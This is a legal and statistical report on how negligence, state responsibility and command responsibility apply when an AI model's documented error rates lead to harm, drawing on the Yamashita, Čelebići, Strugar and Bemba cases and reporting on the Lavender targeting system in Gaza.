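# Command Responsibility, Negligence and "Should Have Known" When a Model's Errors Are on Record

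## What the law asks about knowledge, and what an error rate shows

Under the law of command responsibility, state responsibility and negligence, a superior, a government or a company may have to answer for harm it did not intend. All three bodies of law now bear on the use of AI models, because governments and companies use models to pick out fraud suspects, patients and military targets, and records often show how frequently a given model errs. For example, an official in a benefits agency might approve a list of claimants that a model has flagged for fraud. A test report in the agency's files gives the model's false positive rate, the share of honest people it wrongly flags, as 5%. One claimant on the list has done nothing wrong but loses the payments and then the flat. If an air force had approved a list of targets in the same way, the wrongly flagged person would have been killed. Both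 cases raise much the same legal question of what the decision-makers knew about the model's errors and what they ought to have found out.

In this report, the wrong flag is a kind of error that a test, an audit or a complaint had recorded before anyone was harmed. In *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (Just Security, 2024), Arthur Holland Michel points out that militaries already accept that machines bear no responsibility under the laws of war. Michel argues that because a machine cannot obey the law by being right, it cannot break the law by being wrong, so the fault has to lie with people. But the operator may have the excuse of not knowing the model's hidden assumptions, and the designers may have the excuse of never having seen the problem in testing. The leaders who bought the system are unlikely to face a court martial for it.

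### From intent to liability without fault

American criminal law grades people's states of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, people act purposely when they consciously aim to cause the harmful result, and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated both in the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021). One driver steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going. This driver would prefer a clear road but knows the car will hit the pedestrian.

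Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the same case, described someone who drives at 80 miles an hour through a neighbourhood and paralyses a child, without intending the harm or being certain it would happen. (Civil-law countries have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it.) Under the Code, a person is criminally negligent if they fail to see the risk but should have seen it, like a driver who never notices the signs for a school. Where a statute doesn't specify the level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough for a crime only if the legislature has provided for it.

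Two further standards depend more on the information within a person's reach than on their state of mind, and both matter a great deal when errors are on record. A driver who saw the brake warning light and kept driving "had reason to know" that the brakes were failing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court stated the old rule in *Zdunek v. Thomas* (1934): whatever fairly puts a person on inquiry counts as notice if the means of finding out are at hand, and a person who does not inquire is responsible for what a proper inquiry would have revealed. But CLM's *Unfair Standard?* explains that a jury applying the "reason to know" standard may draw reasonable inferences only from facts the defendant actually had, and may not ask what else the defendant should have known.

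"Should have known" removes that limit. It covers the driver who has never had the brakes inspected and so had no warning to ignore. A rule that requires actual knowledge is at the other extreme. *The State of Lawyer Knowledge*, an article on legal ethics, says that on the most accepted reading, the purpose of such a rule is to exclude a duty to inquire.

Strict liability, or liability without fault, is at the bottom of the scale. A company that transports explosives may have to pay for the damage from an explosion however carefully its driver drove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes the same treatment for a class of AI harms, by analogy with the special rule for abnormally dangerous activities, so that victims would not have to prove a lack of care.

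For the benefits official, much depends on where the test report was. If the official read it and signed anyway, the official may have been reckless. If it lay unread on the desk under a cover note about wrong flags, the official had reason to know. If the vendor kept it but would have handed it over on request, only the "should have known" standard covers the official. The same is true if the agency never tested the model. This creates an incentive not to test, because under "had reason to know" an agency that avoids testing may be in a better legal position than one that tests and files the result.

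### Who answers, and to whom

Under command responsibility, an international tribunal or a national criminal court tries an individual military or civilian superior, usually with prison as the penalty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* (2014) sets out the elements. The superior had authority over a subordinate, knew or should have known of the subordinate's crime, was able to prevent it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Tribunals look for effective control, meaning a material ability to prevent and punish, and formal rank alone is not decisive. The knowledge standard varies with the legal text. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) covers superiors who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was under way or coming. The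 ICRC's study of customary law uses "had reason to know", and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court uses "should have known" for military commanders.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which is a serious obstacle when a model has erred. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies to Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and discusses his example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. Heller treats such mistakes as non-criminal accidents of war. If he is right, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish, and command responsibility does not apply. Bo accepts that this gap exists but denies that it is inevitable, and expects the law to move away from direct intent, towards fault based on knowledge and risk, and towards punishing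 failures of supervision.

The law of State responsibility applies to States rather than individual defendants, and it carries no prison sentence. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists, codified it in a set of articles. A State commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. The conduct of State organs at every level of government is attributable to the State, even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. If an official ignored an agency's internal rule that staff must check each flag, the official's conduct would therefore still be attributable to the State. A private contractor's conduct is also attributable if the law empowers the contractor to exercise governmental authority, or if the contractor acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control.

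Neither condition refers to a state of mind. Whether knowledge matters depends on the obligation. Whether a State has breached a duty to prevent something usually depends on what it could have known, but that may not matter for a flat prohibition. The claimant is typically another State, and a court such as the International Court of Justice can hear the claim only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. A responsible State must stop the wrongful act, offer guarantees against repetition where circumstances call for them, and make full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. The Commission left individual responsibility untouched, so a commander and a State may both be held responsible for the same strike.

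Most civilian victims would turn to negligence. The injured person sues a company, an individual or, where the law allows it, a public body in civil court, and the usual remedy is money. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* says the claimant in an AI case must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the reasonably foreseeable cause of an injury. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, with or without a contract. Duties are narrower for other kinds of loss, which makes it harder to claim for someone who has lost money and a home but was not physically injured.

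A documented error is most useful for proving breach. American courts often look to the custom of the trade, but custom is not decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 tugboat case for the rule that a common practice cannot override a reasonable one. Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it would have removed. It is hard to prove what a reasonable developer would have done inside a large model, so Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes borrowing a doctrine from product liability. Under this proposal, a case should go to the jury without further evidence of breach if the model clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safe performance or behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The claim can still fail on causation, because the benefits claimant has to show that proper care, such as a caseworker's review of each flag, would have caught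 this mistake.

### Reading an error rate

Suppose the agency runs its model over one million claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. The model catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

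Of the 58,500 people on the list, 49,500 are honest, so the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is about 85%. The model has not malfunctioned, and its false positive rate is 5%. It classifies 949,500 people out of a million correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%, although a program that never flagged anybody would score 99%. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, and 5% of the honest claimants is more people than 90% of the fraudsters. If a fifth of claimants were committing fraud, the same model would produce 180,000 right flags and 40,000 wrong ones, and only about 18% of its flags would be wrong.

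An official who sees "5%" in the test report and concludes that one flag in twenty is wrong has therefore understated the share of wrong flags about seventeenfold. The mistake is easy to make, but a careful official could avoid it by asking the vendor how many of the people on the list are likely to be innocent.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of decisions. If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% error rate over 300 decisions, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the expected number of errors is three. Real errors tend to cluster, since one gap in the data can make many decisions wrong. At the same error rate, clustering makes it more likely that a set of decisions has no errors, but sets that do have errors tend to have more of them.

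### Foreseeing some error and foreseeing this one

Someone who signs those 300 decisions can be 95% sure that at least one is wrong, and 99% sure that any given one is right. Lawyers arguing about foreseeability can use either number. General foreseeability means that a reasonable person would have expected some error to occur, while specific foreseeability means that they would have expected this error, to this victim. The general kind is mostly enough in negligence law, where the test is whether harm of that sort to people in that position was foreseeable. Command responsibility has a stricter test. Additional Protocol I refers to information that a subordinate "was committing or was going to commit such a breach", which reads more naturally as a reference to particular crimes than to an error rate.

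The fraud list is different because the two kinds of foreseeability are nearly the same there. Anyone who knows that 85% of the flags are wrong knows that each person on the list is probably innocent. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A documented false discovery rate of 85% could support a finding of knowledge about an individual claimant, but a 1% error rate per decision could not. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the official knew the 85% figure, and the test report contains only the 5% figure.

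Whether near-certainty of harming *somebody* should count as knowingly doing harm is unsettled. In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) discuss what they call aggregative agents, organisations so large that even a tiny probability of injury means someone is sure to be hurt. They cite work by Simons showing that such injurers are hard to distinguish ethically from individuals who knowingly hurt particular people, even if the law may be justified in treating them differently. An individual can also be in this position. One of their examples is a careful truck driver with a 2% chance of injuring someone, who plans to drive every day for ten years and can be practically certain of hurting somebody eventually.

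They argue mainly against the idea that a low enough probability of harm, given the cost of preventing it, amounts to due care. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail in freak weather, affecting at most one ride in 10,000. Its researchers report that they may have found a safer replacement at no extra cost, and the board refuses to hear them. The odds of injury have not changed, so the company still passes the probability test, yet it is plainly indifferent to whether it hurts people.

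Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning rightly point out that everyone accepts some trade of harm against benefit. Truck drivers may exceed 10 miles an hour, and drug companies may sell painkillers that will kill a few of the people who take them. Helmreich and Pritchard answer with a train conductor who naps for ten minutes on the emptiest stretch of track, having correctly calculated that being rested will prevent more accidents than the nap causes. If the train hits someone during the nap, few would accept the calculation as a defence. They also cite a 1962 American case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, in which the court found that a ship's captain breached his duty by keeping to his course after learning that a seaman was missing, although a search looked hopeless. These examples show that care includes some effort on behalf of the people at risk, but courts still weigh costs in ordinary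 negligence cases. A low error rate is therefore a weaker defence for a deployer that was told of a cheap fix for a documented error and refused to look at it.

### When the tested rate does not hold in use

This arithmetic assumes that the model errs as often in use as it did in the test. A small test is also weak evidence of the model's true error rate. A model with a true error rate of 1% would make about 10,000 errors in a million decisions, but it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of making none in 300 test cases. A flawless result on 300 cases is therefore only just enough to make a 1% error rate implausible.

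A larger test reduces the effect of chance on a measured error rate, but it doesn't account for a change in circumstances. As Bo notes, any accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how the model will perform in new conditions, which armed conflict constantly produces. Just Security gives two examples. Software may treat people who dig beside a road at night as insurgents planting bombs, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. Reporting on Gaza describes systems that count frequent changes of phone number as one sign of a combatant, in a place where civilians change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. In each case the model still applies the pattern it learned, but the pattern no longer means the same thing, so the false positive rate rises even though the software has not changed.

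An average error rate can also hide which people the errors affect most. Bo cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that three facial recognition programs were far more accurate on male faces than on female ones, and generally more accurate on lighter skin. A test of the model alone also doesn't show whether a human reviewer would catch its mistakes or approve everything. States have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and Bo leaves open whether 50% or 70% would be enough.

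In court, a deployer can use this uncertainty to argue that its test gave no sign of the failure that occurred. The victim can answer that a careful deployer would have known that the test did not show how the model would perform in the new conditions, and would have kept measuring its errors. Measurement during use is also biased, because the errors that come to light are mostly the ones people complain about. If 200 claimants appeal and 180 win, the agency has learned that at least 180 flags were wrong, but much less about the thousands of people who never appealed, some of whom were guilty and some of whom did not know they could appeal.

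## The Bemba case and the commander's duty to know

Courts have disagreed since 1945 about whether superiors can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes because they failed to discover them. The answer determines how far the incentive not to test a model extends to military commanders.

### Yamashita and the Protocol of 1977

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 to September 1945, while his troops murdered and raped civilians on a vast scale. At his trial in Manila he said that he had neither ordered the crimes nor known of them, and that American attacks had cut him off from his units. A United States military commission convicted him in December 1945, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes.

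Lawyers still dispute whether the military commission convicted Yamashita without proof that he knew of the crimes. The commission called it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits murder, but held that he could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and there was "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts". Either it inferred from the scale of the crimes that Yamashita must have known, or it punished him for not finding out. The United Nations War Crimes Commission, which reported on the post-war trials, thought that crimes so extensive could support both conclusions.

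The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2001), returned to the Yamashita case in its appeal judgment on the Čelebići prison camp. Its judges put most weight on the scale of the crimes over almost eleven months, which should have alerted Yamashita. They found that in other trials of the period where a court had spoken of a duty to know, the accused had also received some warning. For instance, a tribunal had criticised Field Marshal Wilhelm List for not demanding complete information about crimes in occupied territory, but reports of those crimes had reached him. On this reading, crimes can be so widespread and prolonged that they put a commander on notice without any single incriminating document.

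In 1977, the States that drafted Additional Protocol I rejected a broad "should have known" wording for Article 86(2) and chose the narrower "had information" test. Article 87 requires commanders, among other duties, to prevent breaches, and requires a commander who "is aware" of a breach to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

### How much information is enough

In 1992, staff at the Čelebići camp in Bosnia killed and abused detainees. The ICTY's statute made superiors liable if they "knew or had reason to know" of such crimes. The prosecution argued that this covered commanders who had information pointing to crimes, and also those who lacked it because they had seriously failed to obtain information within their reach. The appeal judges rejected the second part of the argument, holding that customary law imposed no general duty to know that would make superiors guilty of subordinates'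 crimes if they breached it. A commander who sets up no monitoring system may face military discipline, but not necessarily a criminal conviction.

Even under this ruling, quite general information can put a commander on notice. The judges gave the example of a commander who has heard that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. The information only has to have been available to the commander, who need not have read it. The judges also accepted that a court may presume knowledge if a person had the means of finding out and deliberately refrained. This weakens the incentive not to test a model, because a commander who cancelled a test for fear of the result may be liable under the ICTY's standard, even though one who never thought of testing may not be.

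The IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest kept by the court that took over the ICTY's remaining work, shows how later judges refined the rule, including how large the risk must be. General Pavle Strugar's forces had shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before they attacked Srđ, the hill above it, in December 1991. The trial judges found that he had reason to know before the attack of "a real and obvious prospect" of more unlawful shelling, but held that he was not on notice until the attack had begun, when the risk became strong. In 2008 the appeal judges called this an error of law. A superior is on notice once the information is alarming enough to justify further inquiry, even if the crime isn't yet likely.

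The appeal judges were stricter about which crime a commander's information must point to. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison where guards beat detainees. A beating is torture in law only if the guard inflicts it for a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession. The judges held in 2003 that knowing about the beatings was not enough to make him liable for torture. He also had to have some information, however general, that pointed to a prohibited purpose.

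In *Hadžihasanović and Kubura* (2008), the judges held that a superior who has left earlier crimes unpunished may be on notice of new ones, depending on the circumstances. In *Bagilishema* (2002), the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges distinguished information about the general situation in an area from information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. They also advised trial judges not to describe superior responsibility as negligence.

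### Article 28 and the road to Bemba's conviction

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), adopted in 1998, has separate tests for military commanders and other superiors. Under Article 28(a), military commanders can be liable if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so. Under Article 28(b), other superiors, such as ministers or company directors, must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. In both cases, the crimes must also have resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

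Jean-Pierre Bemba was the first person the ICC convicted under this article. He led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and was commander-in-chief of its army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help President Ange-Félix Patassé against a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered and raped civilians and pillaged their property.

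The prosecutor first argued that Bemba was a co-perpetrator who had intended the crimes. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the pre-trial judges refused to send that charge to trial. Article 30, the Statute's default rule, requires intent and knowledge. The judges read this to mean that a person who doesn't want a harmful result must at least be virtually certain that it will follow, so recklessness is not enough. The prosecutor relied partly on earlier crimes by MLC troops, but the judges replied that crimes on past operations did not mean crimes would certainly occur on the next. A prosecutor who offered a model's past errors as proof of intent would face the same objection.

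The judges sent Bemba to trial under Article 28. They described "should have known" as a form of negligence, with a lower level of fault than Article 30 requires. On their reading, a commander has an active duty to find out what the troops are doing, whatever information is already at hand. The ICTY had refused to recognise this duty in customary law. A commentary at International Justice Monitor criticised the judges for relying on the ICTY trial judgment in the *Blaškić* case without noting that the appeal judges had rejected the relevant passage in 2004. This objection weakens the judges' reasoning more than their conclusion, because the Rome Statute uses different words from the ICTY's statute and its drafters presumably chose them for a reason. The judges' reading of "should have known" did not affect the decision to send Bemba to trial, because they found enough evidence that he had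 actually known about the crimes.

The trial judges also relied on actual knowledge when they convicted Bemba in the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2016). He later received an 18-year sentence. His lawyers complained in the *Prosecutor v Jean Pierre Bemba Gombo Appellant Brief* (2016) that the judges had conflated actual knowledge with "should have known".

Bemba responded to the allegations by speaking to his troops, setting up inquiries and writing to the United Nations representative in the country. The trial judges found these efforts inadequate. One inquiry did not pursue reports of rape and led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for pillaging minor goods and small sums. A commission on pillaging consisted entirely of MLC officials and apparently interviewed no soldiers. During a fact-finding mission to the town of Sibut, armed MLC soldiers moved among the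 people reporters were interviewing. The judges concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed measures he could have taken, such as supervising the troops properly, investigating seriously, keeping soldiers away from civilians and withdrawing them sooner.

### The acquittal

The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) overturned the conviction by three votes to two. The majority first ruled that many of the criminal acts lay outside the charges. In a separate ICC (2018) opinion, Judges Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison counted the remaining acts as one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority then acquitted Bemba of these because the trial judges had made seven serious errors in deciding that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

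Several of the errors concerned Bemba's distance from the events. He was a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, and his investigators had depended on local cooperation. The trial judges had also ignored his claim, which the prosecutor did not contest, that he had written to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry. They had blamed him for the inquiries' poor results without showing that he knew of serious shortcomings and had the power to correct them. And they had treated his wish to protect the MLC's reputation as a sign of bad faith, although a commander can want good publicity and still take effective measures.

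The majority also criticized the trial judges for never estimating how many crimes the troops had committed, since measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been adequate against 20. It added that no one had told Bemba before trial that he would have to answer for failing to redeploy his troops away from civilians.

The majority based these findings on a general view of the commander's duty. It wrote that Article 28 "is not a form of strict liability" and that commanders may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a measure, including its effect on military operations. They may choose the least disruptive option that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must guard against hindsight and identify the specific step that a diligent commander would have taken at the time.

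Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, in their ICC (2018) dissent, would have upheld the conviction. The trial judges' account of the inquiries gives that view some support, because an inquiry into mass rape that doesn't pursue reports of rape is a poor measure whatever its motive. The majority answered that a conviction required proof that Bemba knew of the defect and could have corrected it.

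The acquittal did not change the knowledge standard. Before the appeal hearing, the judges had asked the parties how to interpret "should have known", whether it differs materially from "had reason to know", and how it relates to the civilian test. They had also asked whether the prosecutor must prove that the commander's failure caused the crimes, and to what degree. The majority judgment did not settle these questions, so the appeal judges have not endorsed the pre-trial chamber's 2009 reading.

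### Whether a model can be a subordinate

In all of these cases, the subordinates were people who had committed crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that command responsibility can also apply to what a machine does. Spadaro (2023) describes and rejects their argument in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it, or restrict its targets, area and hours of operation. They think this closely resembles a commander's control over soldiers. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. In law, effective control also includes the ability to punish, and a commander cannot discipline a model or refer it for prosecution. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that reprogramming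 or deactivation could replace punishment, but Spadaro doubts that either would serve the same purposes. That doubt goes slightly too far, because deactivation does serve one purpose of punishment, incapacitation, though it expresses no blame and deters nothing.

Even if a model counted as a subordinate, it would have to commit a crime for its commander to be liable. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which a machine cannot form. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the physical part of the crime should suffice. They compare the machine to a subordinate with an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. That subordinate may escape punishment, but on one view the superior is still liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro objects that this analogy would apply an exception to every case, because a machine always lacks intent.

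Other writers accept that the present doctrine doesn't fit and would change it by amending the Rome Statute, concluding a new treaty, or revising army manuals and military codes until customary law follows. Spadaro thinks this would make whoever is nominally in control of a weapon criminally liable for mere negligence, and would rather ensure that a human has enough control to be directly responsible. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing failures of supervision, which would be a middle course. A separate offence of failing to supervise a weapon would carry its own, lower penalty, and the court would not have to treat the weapon as a soldier or convict the commander of murder.

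### The commander with analysts and the commander without

Under current law, a commander's responsibility for a crime committed with a model depends on whether the commander has human subordinates who use it. Suppose a colonel commands a team of analysts who approve or reject the targets that a model proposes. The analysts are subordinates, so the colonel may be responsible if they commit a crime with the model. Spadaro derives the colonel's duties from existing case law. They include training the analysts in how the system fails and how to shut it down, limiting where and when they use it, and obtaining reports after attacks. If the reports reveal violations, the colonel may have to suspend use of the system until someone has corrected it.

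Now suppose that the colonel activates a weapon that selects and attacks targets without an analyst. If it hits civilians, no subordinate has committed a crime, so command responsibility does not apply. The colonel may be directly liable for ordering an unlawful attack, but only if the colonel had the mental state that the crime requires. Failing to take feasible precautions breaches the law of war, and the State may be responsible for that breach, but Spadaro notes that it is not in itself an international crime. Removing the analysts can therefore reduce the colonel's risk of prosecution, although it also removes a safeguard.

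If a model misidentifies a bus for the first time and an analyst honestly believes it, the analyst makes the same kind of mistake as in Heller's tank example, and the first commander may also avoid responsibility. But Spadaro argues that the malfunction puts both of them on notice for the future. If analysts keep using the faulty system with the state of mind that the crime requires, the colonel is responsible for failing to stop them.

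The required state of mind depends on the legal text. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC generally requires virtual certainty, which a single earlier malfunction can hardly establish. Additional Protocol I refers to attacks made "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets to include recklessness. An analyst who keeps approving the model's flags after the bus incident, hoping they are correct, fits the Protocol's standard much better than the Rome Statute's.

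### When a test report is notice

Suppose a report in the colonel's files shows that the model has a 5% false positive rate, meaning it labels 5% of civilians as fighters. The figure is low, but *Strugar* suggests that a modest risk can be enough to require further inquiry. The report doesn't need to name a future victim, since *Čelebići* allows the information to be general. It also doesn't matter that the colonel never opened the report.

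*Krnojelac* is a greater obstacle for the prosecutor. The report describes the model's mistakes, but command responsibility concerns the analysts' crimes. The report is like evidence that prisoners were beaten but not why. The colonel knows that civilians may die by mistake but has no information that analysts are attacking people they know, or strongly suspect, to be civilians. An audit of the analysts would be better evidence, particularly if it showed that they approved flags despite signs in the file that the target was a civilian.

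If the model's false discovery rate is very high, most of its flags are wrong. Analysts who know this but approve every flag are close to knowing that they are attacking civilians. A colonel who has the figure and also knows that the analysts reject nothing then has information about their conduct as well as about the software.

The table applies the three standards to a case in which auditing the analysts would reveal crimes. It uses the 2009 pre-trial reading of "should have known".

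| State of the audit | Had reason to know | Should have known (military) | Consciously disregarded (civilian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior read it | Met | Met | Met if it clearly indicates crimes and the superior ignored it |
| It lay unread in the superior's files | Met | Met | Probably not met |
| A contractor held it and would have supplied it | Arguable, because available information can be enough | Met if a careful commander would have asked | Probably not met |
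| Nobody carried one out | Not met, unless the superior deliberately avoided it | Met if a careful commander would have ordered one | Probably not met |

After *Bemba*, a prosecutor who proved notice would also have to name the measure the colonel should have taken and show that it was available. "Supervise the model better" would be too vague. Having a second analyst review every flag in a residential district would be specific, and a good test report may even recommend it. The colonel could answer that the extra review would have delayed urgent operations and that a less burdensome restriction seemed likely to work. If the colonel ordered an audit and the auditors did it badly, the prosecutor would have to show that the colonel knew of serious defects in the audit and had the authority and means to correct them.

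Distance may help a senior commander less than it helped Bemba. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, from artillery to precision weapons, that have separated those who use force from those who suffer it without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs force. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought that the main duty to prevent crimes falls on the immediate commander, because senior commanders cannot effectively control thousands of soldiers. They would hold commanders accountable only for people whose conduct they can monitor. But software can log each flag and approval, and a general in another country with access to the log can see how often a team overrules the model. The log won't show what the analysts were thinking or who died, but it makes it harder to argue that monitoring was impossible.

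### The company executive

Executives have been tried before for war crimes committed in their businesses. The court that tried the German industrialist Hermann Röchling after the Second World War held that he had a duty to stay informed about the treatment of deported workers in his plants. It also found that he could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms they wore when he inspected the plants. In *Čelebići*, the ICTY judges treated the uniforms as the information that put him on notice, and left open whether customary law applies the same test to civilian and military superiors.

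The civilian test in Article 28(b) is more favourable to an executive than the military test is to a colonel. An unread report is unlikely to be enough, because it is difficult to consciously disregard information one is unaware of. Even a report the executive has read must "clearly" indicate subordinates' crimes, and an average error rate rarely does. Courts could still interpret the words more broadly. The Case Matrix Network's digest of international criminal law illustrates the civilian test with a 2013 Rwanda tribunal judgment that applied "had reason to know". But that tribunal had a different statute, so the judgment is weak authority for reading Article 28(b) more broadly.

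The executive must also have had effective authority over the people who committed the crime. An executive whose company sells a targeting model to an army has authority over the company's engineers, but not usually over the soldiers who use the model. Command responsibility could apply if the engineers were guilty of a war crime. Spadaro notes that this would require a link between their work and the armed conflict, a causal connection to the attack, and the mental state the crime requires. An engineer's bug report about misidentified vehicles would fall well short of showing such a crime, whereas a message telling the executive that the team was adjusting the model so that a customer could target civilians would be much stronger evidence.

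Article 28 covers executives at an insurer or a benefits contractor only if their subordinates commit an international crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, and wrongly stopping a payment is not normally one. Company law is more likely to require them to monitor what the model does.

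## Lavender, a targeting system with a reported ten per cent error rate

Israeli intelligence officers say that during the war in Gaza, the army measured how often a targeting model was wrong and then decided to rely on it. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published jointly with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on six officers who used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military disputes their account.

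### What the officers described and what the army denies

The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on their resemblance to known members. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had some 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

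In earlier wars the army had targeted only a few dozen senior operatives in their homes, and officers had examined each case at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. The army usually bombed these men at home at night. Two officers said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

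The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 Magazine that no such kill list existed. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that appearing in it is never enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander has to assess the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. In the IDF's view, the tools make mistakes less likely.

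These accounts are partly compatible, since the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. But the officers also say the army authorised the shortcut, and the two sides disagree about what Lavender is. Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed four of the military's digital tools, also describes it as a system that rates people. The IDF statement includes no accuracy figure or mention of a sample check.

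### What ten per cent means

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. A post for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, uses the same two figures to conclude that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, the 10% is a false discovery rate, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, and it needs no correction for how rare militants are. The same errors would sound far less serious as a false positive rate, because 3,700 is about 0.16% of the more than two million residents who belonged to no armed group.

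The figure of 3,700 isn't an estimate of deaths. The army may not have attacked everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family.

A random sample of several hundred people is large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If it contained 300 people, a result of 10% is compatible with a true error rate of roughly 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people on the full list. Sampling error was therefore a smaller problem than how the checkers judged whether an identification was correct. They could only compare Lavender's output with other intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes. +972 Magazine's sources said that a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. A checker who relied on the same phone records would have marked the relative as correctly identified.

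The 10% error rate also depends on how the checkers defined a militant. +972 Magazine says in one place that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas and in another that 10% of targets weren't in its armed wing. The first group is larger, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers, who are normally civilians under the law of war. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct selections, and the true share of civilians on the list would have been above 10%.

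The sample also measured the error rate only at the threshold in use at the time. One officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose a list of 20,000 people has an error rate of 10%, and the army lowers the threshold to add 17,000 more, of whom 25% are wrong. The list now has 6,250 errors, or about 17%, but an officer who remembers the original check will still think the rate is 10%.

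### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be customary law too. Wolf uses Lavender as an example without assuming that the press reports are accurate.

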